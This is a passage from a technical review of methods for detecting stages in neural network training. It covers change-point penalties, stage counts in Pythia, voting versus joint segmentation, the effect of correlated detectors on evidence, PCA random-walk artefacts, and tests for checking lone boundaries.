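A penalty below 13.3 gives three stages, a penalty between 13.3 and 450.7 gives two, and a higher penalty gives one. A BIC penalty for this problem is 2σ² log n, where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of checkpoints. With σ² = 1 the penalty is 9.2, so the small step usually counts as a stage boundary. With σ² = 2 it is 18.4, and the small step usually doesn't. Two signals with the same underlying steps can therefore give different numbers of stages just because one is noisier.

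The results of a threshold rule depend on how often the signal is measured. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026) measured every 5 epochs, over 50 epochs, how well image classifiers separated their classes internally. It counted a transition whenever this measure moved by more than 5% of its starting value in any of four layers. The average count ranged from 0.4 in some of the shallowest networks to 8.7 in some of the deepest.

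Since there were only about ten intervals between checks, a count of 8.7 means nearly every interval contained a "transition". That fits continuous change better than nine separate stages. If a measure rose steadily by 4% of its starting value every 5 epochs, this rule would count no transitions, but checking every 10 epochs would give five, because each rise would then be 8%.

Jithendrakumar didn't test other thresholds and hadn't kept the curves needed to do so later. On CIFAR-10, networks with more transitions had lower test accuracy, with a correlation of −0.84. The correlation was +0.04 after correcting for differences between the three architectures, so the number of transitions mostly distinguished one architecture from another.

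### How many stages does Pythia have?

Pythia shows how far stage counts can differ within one family of models. Besides its weight statistics and probes, researchers have tracked its massive activations, which are single internal values that can be thousands of times larger than the typical value in their layer. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median in Pythia models of nine sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion weights.

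| Signal | Periods | Approximate boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics, with an HMM | 5, chosen in advance | 2,000–18,000; 18,000–42,000; 58,000–73,000; 94,000–114,000 |
| Linguistic probe scores | 3 | 1,000 and 10,000 |
| Angle between successive probes | 3 | 1,000 and 10,000 |
| Massive activations, first and last layers | 2 | A peak within the first 60,000 steps |
| Massive activations, middle layers | 1 | None |

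The angle between probes, which describes the geometry of the model's representations, has the same two approximate boundaries as the probe scores. The HMM has only one transition near those boundaries and three later ones. The time axis partly explains the difference. After step 1,000, Pythia's checkpoints are evenly spaced in steps, so 86% of them come after step 10,000. On a log axis starting at step 1, that part of training takes up only 22% of the length. The HMM weights every checkpoint equally, so it has far more data for dividing late training into stages than for dividing early training.

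The massive activations also show that a count can depend on the layer. In the middle layers of most models, the ratio climbs throughout training, while in the first and last few layers it peaks and then declines. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fit both patterns with one formula:

f(t) = A · e^(−λx) · log x + K, with x = γt + t₀

The formula explains 98.4% of the variance on average across 188 layers. For positive A and λ, it has exactly one peak, where x log x = 1/λ, and with λ = 0 it has none. Fitting this formula can therefore identify at most two stages, even if the network has more.

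Elgaar and Amiri found another change that the HMM doesn't identify as a separate state. In models of up to 160 million weights trained on randomly ordered data, a few directions suddenly came to dominate the output layer late in training. This didn't happen when the data was sorted, yet the 14-million-weight runs passed through the same five HMM states under every order. Someone who tracked only the output layer would have reported an extra boundary in the random runs.

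These counts don't contradict each other, because each measures something different at its own level of detail. So a claim like "Pythia has five stages" is incomplete without the signal, the time axis and the rule for choosing the number of stages.

### Voting and joint segmentation

Voting and joint segmentation are the two basic ways to combine signals into one list of boundaries. In voting, each detector produces its own list, and a boundary stays if enough detectors have one near it. Joint segmentation fits all the signals together with a single shared list, as a hidden Markov model does.

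Here are three invented lists, in which detector B is early at the second boundary and detector C misses the third:

| Detector | First boundary | Second boundary | Third boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| B | 10,000 | 24,000 | 60,000 |
| C | 10,000 | 30,000 | None |

Joint segmentation needs curves as well as dates. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000, and each of three detectors has a curve that rises by 1 at each of its dates and is otherwise flat. The method fits flat segments to the curves between shared boundaries, then adds the squared errors for all three curves to a fixed penalty for each boundary.

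| Method | Setting | Resulting boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Two of three within 5,000 steps | 10,000; 30,000; 60,000 |
| Voting | All three within 5,000 steps | 10,000 |
| Voting | All three within 6,000 steps, median date | 10,000; 30,000 |
| Joint segmentation | Penalty of 12 | 10,000; 30,000; 60,000 |
| Joint segmentation | Penalty of 3 | 10,000; 24,000; 30,000; 60,000 |
| Joint segmentation | Penalty of 12, B's curve twice as tall | 10,000; 24,000; 60,000 |

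If a boundary needs two votes, neither the early date nor the missing date changes the result. Requiring all three votes removes a boundary on which two detectors agree exactly, because the third has no date for it. The result also depends on the tolerance window, since B's early date counts as agreeing with the others only when the window reaches 6,000 steps.

In joint segmentation, the shared boundary at 30,000 adds an error of 14 · 6/20 = 4.2 for B's curve, because 14 of its checkpoints at one level and 6 at the next fall in the same segment. A boundary at 24,000 would fit B perfectly but add an error of 5 to each of the other two curves. The method therefore places a single boundary at 30,000, unless the penalty for an extra boundary is below 4.2. In that case it keeps both boundaries, which results in one more stage.

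Doubling the height of B's curve multiplies its squared error by four, from 4.2 to 16.8. Misfitting A and C then adds less error than misfitting B, so the boundary moves to 24,000. Hu and colleagues standardise their statistics first to avoid this. Voting doesn't have this problem because it uses only the dates, but several detectors that measure nearly the same thing can still outvote the rest.

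Joint segmentation works better when a change is weak but appears in many curves. For example, if each curve has 100 checkpoints and a noise variance of 1, a boundary in a single curve adds one date and one level, so the BIC penalty is 2 log 100 ≈ 9.2. A boundary shared by three curves adds one date and three levels, so the penalty is 4 log 100 ≈ 18.4.

| Improvement in squared error | Separate detectors | Joint segmentation |
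|---|---|---|
| 8 in each of three curves | Missed by all three | Found, since 24 exceeds 18.4 |
| 12 in one curve, 0 in the others | Found by one | Missed, since 12 is below 18.4 |

The second case matters for changes confined to a few attention heads, which a joint fit dominated by whole-model statistics could easily miss. Joint segmentation also assigns the boundary at 60,000 to C, although C's curve doesn't change there. Anyone using joint segmentation to study agreement should therefore publish the separate dates too, because the combined list doesn't show which detectors were early and which detected no change.

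Hu and colleagues compared 14 statistics with the L2 norm alone, which comes close to testing a consensus against a single signal, but they compared only the number of states, not when each begins and ends. The two Pythia studies don't score their HMM boundaries against those from single signals either.

The modular addition runs would suit such a test because accuracy isn't among the 14 statistics and some of the 40 runs converge thousands of epochs before others. A researcher could fit one HMM to all the statistics and another to the L2 norm alone, and choose in advance which state change should mark generalisation in each. They could then check which HMM places that change closer to the jump in accuracy on held-out seeds. Both HMMs would need the same number of states, since one with more states has more chances to place a boundary near the jump.

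## When agreement between signals is evidence of a real stage

Giving each detector one vote makes sense only if the detectors can fail independently. The argument for voting is called triangulation. If two methods that would fail for different reasons place a stage boundary at the same training step, a real change is usually a more likely explanation than an artefact that affected both methods at that step. The more the methods differ in how they can fail, the stronger this evidence is.

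### What agreement is worth in numbers

In Bayesian terms, each detection multiplies the odds that a boundary is real by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the rate at which the detector marks real boundaries divided by the rate at which it marks candidate steps with no boundary. Suppose three detectors each independently mark 80% of real boundaries and 20% of candidate steps with no boundary. Each detection then multiplies the odds by 4, and all three together multiply them by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A candidate that starts with odds of 1 to 4 ends with odds of 16 to 1.

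Multiplying is valid only if the detectors' errors are independent given the truth. Once you know whether the boundary is real, one detector's result must tell you nothing more about another's. Suppose instead that a shared cause makes all three give the same answer a fraction r of the time, and that they otherwise act independently. The combined ratio is then

[0.8r + 0.512(1 − r)] / [0.2r + 0.008(1 − r)]

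| r | Combined ratio | Probability that the boundary is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 19.9 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 61% |
| 1 | 4 | 50% |

A small overlap does most of the damage, because three independent false alarms are so rare that even an occasional shared one dominates.

In this example, r is also the correlation between any two detectors' results, given the truth. For k signals with equal variance and equal pairwise correlation r, averaging them reduces the noise only as much as averaging this many independent signals would:

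effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Signals | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 14 | 14 | 3.89 | 1.87 | 1.23 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

If the 14 weight statistics in the hidden Markov models had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide less evidence than two independent ones. The formula is exact for the average strength of evidence from normally distributed signals, but only a rough guide for yes-or-no detections. For example, for three detectors with r = 0.1, it gives 2.5 effective signals and a ratio of 4^2.5 = 32, compared with 19.9 in the first table.

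The relevant correlation, r, is between the two detectors' errors. The raw correlation between their curves can't be used to estimate it, because good detectors also move together when they respond to real changes. A researcher could instead measure the same checkpoints again with fresh data and sampling noise, and check whether the two detectors' dates shift together. Running both detectors on simulated training paths without stages would show whether their false dates coincide.

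### How the detectors depend on each other

The loss, the LLC, the Hessian statistics and ED are all computed from the outputs of the same network, and some of them are closely related mathematically.

The LLC estimate is a difference between losses, and the Hessian describes how the loss curves, so the two overlap. Take a checkpoint where the gradient is zero and the loss is quadratic nearby, with non-negative Hessian eigenvalues h₁, h₂ and so on. If the sampler works perfectly, the LLC estimate is

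λ̂ = ½ Σ nβhᵢ / (nβhᵢ + γ)

where γ is the strength of the spring that holds the samples near the checkpoint. Let nβ = 20 and γ = 100, which are close to the small language model's settings. A steep direction with h = 500 contributes 0.495, and doubling its curvature adds almost nothing. The true LLC behaves in the same way. But a shallow direction with h = 0.05 contributes only 0.005, and doubling its curvature doubles the contribution. In shallow directions, the estimate is therefore mostly a measure of curvature.

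This overlap weakens the Hessian traces' support for the LLC curves of single attention heads. But the overlap is far from complete. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression run, the LLC keeps rising between steps 20,000 and 40,000 while the Hessian statistics fall.

The LLC estimate also depends on how fast the loss is falling. If the gradient g isn't zero, the samples drift downhill, which lowers the estimate by about (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ in shallow directions, or 4‖g‖² with the settings above. Like Fisher information in BERT, ‖g‖² is tied to how fast the loss falls, so a change in that speed can change the LLC estimate even if the degeneracy stays the same.

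ED and the loss can be even more closely linked. Hoogland and colleagues point out that a squared-error loss is the squared distance between the network's outputs and the correct ones. In its general definition, a form is a point from which the squared distance to the path has three zero derivatives. If a loss plateau is flat enough to have three zero derivatives, the point representing the correct outputs is therefore a form. That form would match the plateau by definition, so the match would not help confirm that the stage is real.

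Their ED signal for the regression model is less dependent on the loss than this suggests. They recorded 80 output numbers per input sequence, and the loss uses only 8 of them. The other 72 depend on the same weights, but the loss doesn't directly constrain their values, so they may drift. This makes ED more vulnerable to a different artefact.

The LLC and ED dates for the regression model come from the same training run, but the two detectors used different checkpoints, data and smoothing. The LLC used 190 checkpoints, while ED used 5,000, spaced 100 steps apart, so checkpoint spacing adds very little uncertainty to the ED dates. At the 40,000-step boundary, checkpoint spacing means ED's lead of 5,500 steps could be anywhere from about 3,000 to 8,000. That range would be wider if both detectors had used checkpoints 5,000 steps apart. The LLC used about a million samples, and ED used 1,024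 sequences. The researchers smoothed the LLC with a Gaussian process and the ED path with a Gaussian kernel, so a single smoothing setting can't have produced both dates.

### Random paths have turning points too

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a path with no stages at all. They studied a random walk in which every step is an independent random displacement, in many more dimensions than there are steps. For a long walk of n steps, the position along the kth component at step t is proportional to

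cos(πkt/n)

and that component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

PCA therefore gives nearly the same smooth waves for every such walk. The first component moves from one side to the other without turning back. The second turns once, halfway through, and the third turns at one third and two thirds of the way. Plotting one component against another gives a regular pattern called a Lissajous curve, which is a parabola for the first two. A steady drift doesn't remove the effect, because the first component absorbs the drift and the others behave as before.

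Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed the formulas on a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. They also trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. In the middle of training, the path of its weights strongly resembled a random walk, although the first component accounted for more of the variance than it would in a random walk.

The variance shares in the two transformers of Hoogland and colleagues are also close to those of a random walk:

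| Component | Random walk | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61% | 56% | 65% |
| Second | 15% | 15% | 8% |
| Third | 7% | 7% | 5% |

Three components account for 78% of the variance in each transformer. This is not evidence of organised development, because three components account for 83% of the variance in a random walk.

Some of the turning points also match those of a random walk. The language model trained for 50,000 steps, so if ED used evenly spaced checkpoints from the whole run, a random walk's third component would turn at about step 16,700. ED's second form is at step 17,700, and only the third component turns near it, as in a random walk. The first form, at step 7,000, is harder to explain this way because the second and third components both turn near it, much earlier than they would in a random walk.

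In the regression run, a random walk's third component would turn at about step 166,700, close to the fourth form at 168,900. This match is less convincing because the network's first component also turns there, which a random walk's first component never does. The formula also assumes steps of equal size, but the regression model's learning rate rises until step 250,000 and then falls. If the random steps grow and shrink in proportion to a learning rate that starts and ends near zero, the third component turns at about 201,000 and 299,000.

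The language model's second form may be an artefact, which would make the agreement between ED and the LLC much weaker evidence of real stages. Two random dates had about a 1.4% chance of matching two LLC boundaries within a factor of 1.1. If real stages would produce two such matches half the time, the likelihood ratio is about 35 in favour of real stages. But if the second form would appear near step 17,000 in any run of this length, chance has to explain only the first form's match. The probability of that match is about 10%, so the ratio falls to 5.

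A researcher could test whether the turn reflects a real change, without any new training, by leaving out the last 10,000 steps and repeating the PCA. A turn produced by a random walk would move from step 16,700 to 13,300, while a turn caused by a real change near step 17,000 should stay roughly where it is.

### The checks on forms, and a null for grokking

To guard against this artefact, Hoogland and colleagues plotted each of the networks' components over time beside the components of a simulated random walk with 5,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Many of the networks' components resembled the random walk's waves only during certain stages. This is evidence against a pure random walk, but the comparison was made by eye and doesn't measure how often the method finds false forms.

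The requirement that a form appear in every pair of components rules out many accidental turns, but their numerical check of it is incomplete. Write γ_k for the path's position along component k, and q_k for the form's. If every pair meets the requirement exactly, the first three derivatives of (γ_k − q_k)² must be zero for each component. The first two are:

- First derivative: 2(γ_k − q_k)γ_k′
- Second derivative: 2γ_k′² + 2(γ_k − q_k)γ_k″

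They check whether the first derivative is zero, which happens if the component has stopped (γ_k′ = 0) or has the same value as the form (γ_k = q_k). But if γ_k = q_k, the second derivative is 2γ_k′², which is zero only if the component has also stopped. An exact form of this kind therefore needs all three components to stop at the same moment.

Hoogland and colleagues say they don't see the whole path stop like this, so their forms can meet the requirement only approximately. A random walk might meet it equally well, and they don't report searching simulated walks for forms. The revised version of their study no longer includes ED, so the evidence that ED and the LLC agree comes only from the first version.

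In grokking research, Xu compared real weight paths with simulated random walks whose steps had the same lengths but random directions. For each path, Xu measured the share of variance along the first principal component. In SCAN and Dyck runs that grokked, the real share was more than 3 standard deviations above the random-walk null. In modular arithmetic, it was 5 to 20 standard deviations above.

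A difference of many standard deviations can still be small. In a random walk with equal steps in 10,000 dimensions, the first component's share of the variance is about 61%, with a standard deviation of only about 0.4 percentage points between walks. A share of 68% would be only 7 percentage points higher, but nearly 20 standard deviations above the null. Xu's control runs without weight decay can't replace this random-walk null, because their shares were much lower, at only 15–30%.

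This null tests how concentrated the path is, but not whether the date of a change is real. To test the date, Xu could apply the same turnover rule to the simulated paths. In a random walk with equal step sizes, the share would stay near 61% at any length, so the fall from 87% to 52% in a Dyck run doesn't look like a random walk. But changing step sizes could also move the share, so the simulated paths need to have the same step sizes as the real run.

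### When a different method adds something

Philosophers of science discuss the same problem under the name robustness analysis. William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that a result is more trustworthy if several independent methods reach it. He also warned of illusory robustness, where the methods share an assumption that nobody has noticed.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober made this objection in a 1993 discussion of models in biology. Anything that all the models in a set imply must be true if at least one of the models is true. But if nobody knows that one of them is true, their agreement may reflect only what they have in common. Similarly, five detectors of training stages that all use the same unrepresentative batch of text could agree on a time for a stage boundary that a different batch would not give.

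Requiring complete independence would be too strict, since every detector here uses the same network. Under a more practical standard that Jonah Schupbach proposed in 2018, a new method adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation of the results so far. We should expect it to agree with those results if the main hypothesis is true, and to disagree if the rival is true. Two methods can therefore be diverse for testing one rival explanation but redundant for testing another.

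| Rival explanation | Agreement that adds little | A more useful check |
|---|---|---|
| PCA turned a drifting path into waves | ED on another set of outputs | PCA on a shorter part of the run |
| Smoothing created the turn | Another curve with the same smoothing | The unsmoothed signal |
| The sampler gave a misleading LLC curve | LLCs of single heads with the same settings | New sampler settings and noise |
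| The batch of data was unusual | Any signal from the same batch | A fresh batch |
| An outside event changed the whole run | Almost any other signal | A run without that event |

By this standard, Hoogland and colleagues' plots of the unsmoothed distance to each form are useful evidence against the smoothing explanation, even though they come from the same ED data. They are much weaker evidence against the PCA artefact, because the centre of the form still comes from the PCA curve.

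A probe score can rule out the PCA artefact, but if researchers choose the score after they see the boundary, the two may agree only because the researchers picked a score that matched.

### How to read a lone detection

When only one detector finds a boundary, the others' failure to find it sometimes counts against it. For the three detectors in the first example, with independent errors, one detection multiplies the odds that the boundary is real by 4, and each non-detection multiplies them by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. The combined ratio is 1/4, so a candidate that began with a 20% chance of being real now has about a 6% chance.

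Now suppose the two silent detectors can't detect this kind of change. They are silent 80% of the time whether or not the boundary is real, so their ratio is 1. The combined ratio is 4, and the candidate's probability rises to 50%. The same results support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the silent detectors can detect the change. In Kakati's image encoders, for example, most of the silent signals were poor at detecting the loss that the probes found.

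At the regression transformer's last LLC boundary, step 320,000, the Hessian statistics have no turning point, and the closest ED form is more than 150,000 steps away. But the weights changed in a way that the LLC should be able to detect. In the two stages before the boundary, many weights in the layer normalisation modules, which rescale the network's internal values, shrank towards zero. This shrinking and a decline in performance on unusually large inputs both ended at about the boundary.

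If one of these weights is exactly zero, the weights that read from its position no longer affect the output. With 64 such weights, each previously in a quadratic direction, the LLC would fall by 64 × ½ = 32. The measured LLC fell by 44.1 between steps 126,000 and 320,000. The loss fell by only 0.05 over the same period, so such a change may not be obvious in the loss curve. Shallow directions could also disappear without much effect on the largest Hessian eigenvalues. The lack of a clear change in the loss or these eigenvalues is therefore only weak evidence against the boundary.

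The explanation is still incomplete. Hoogland and colleagues note that some of the weights don't reach zero, and that they haven't established how much the shrinking contributes to the fall in the LLC. They also found the boundaries before they looked for changes in the network.

The one-layer language model's LLC boundary at step 400 has less support because no one has proposed a change in the weights that would explain it. It could reflect a real change that the behavioural scores miss, or an error in the LLC estimate.

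Four tests would help to tell these possibilities apart:

1. **Repeat the measurement.** Recompute the signal at the same checkpoints with fresh data, new noise and other reasonable settings. If the boundary disappears, it was probably an error. If it remains, it could still be an artefact that affects every repetition.
2. **Run the detector where there is no stage.** For ED, this means simulated random walks with matching step sizes. For the LLC, it could mean a small model whose loss landscape is known and whose weights move gradually. The number of false boundaries gives the denominator of the likelihood ratio.
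3. **Plant the suspected change.** For the 320,000 boundary, start from the checkpoint at step 126,000 and set the shrinking weights to the values they have at step 320,000. If the LLC falls but the other signals barely move, those signals are insensitive to this change.
4. **Prevent the change.** Continue training from step 126,000 with the same weights held fixed, and compare the result with an ordinary branch. If the boundary disappears, those weights are probably part of its cause.

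The third test checks whether the detectors that showed no change could have found it, and the fourth checks whether the change produced the boundary. A researcher needs both, because a detector can respond to a planted change that had nothing to do with the date of the original boundary. Fixing the weights could disrupt training generally, so the fourth test needs a control branch that fixes an equal number of other layer normalisation weights. Hoogland and colleagues likewise call for work to establish a causal link between changes in degeneracy and changes in the network's structure and behaviour.
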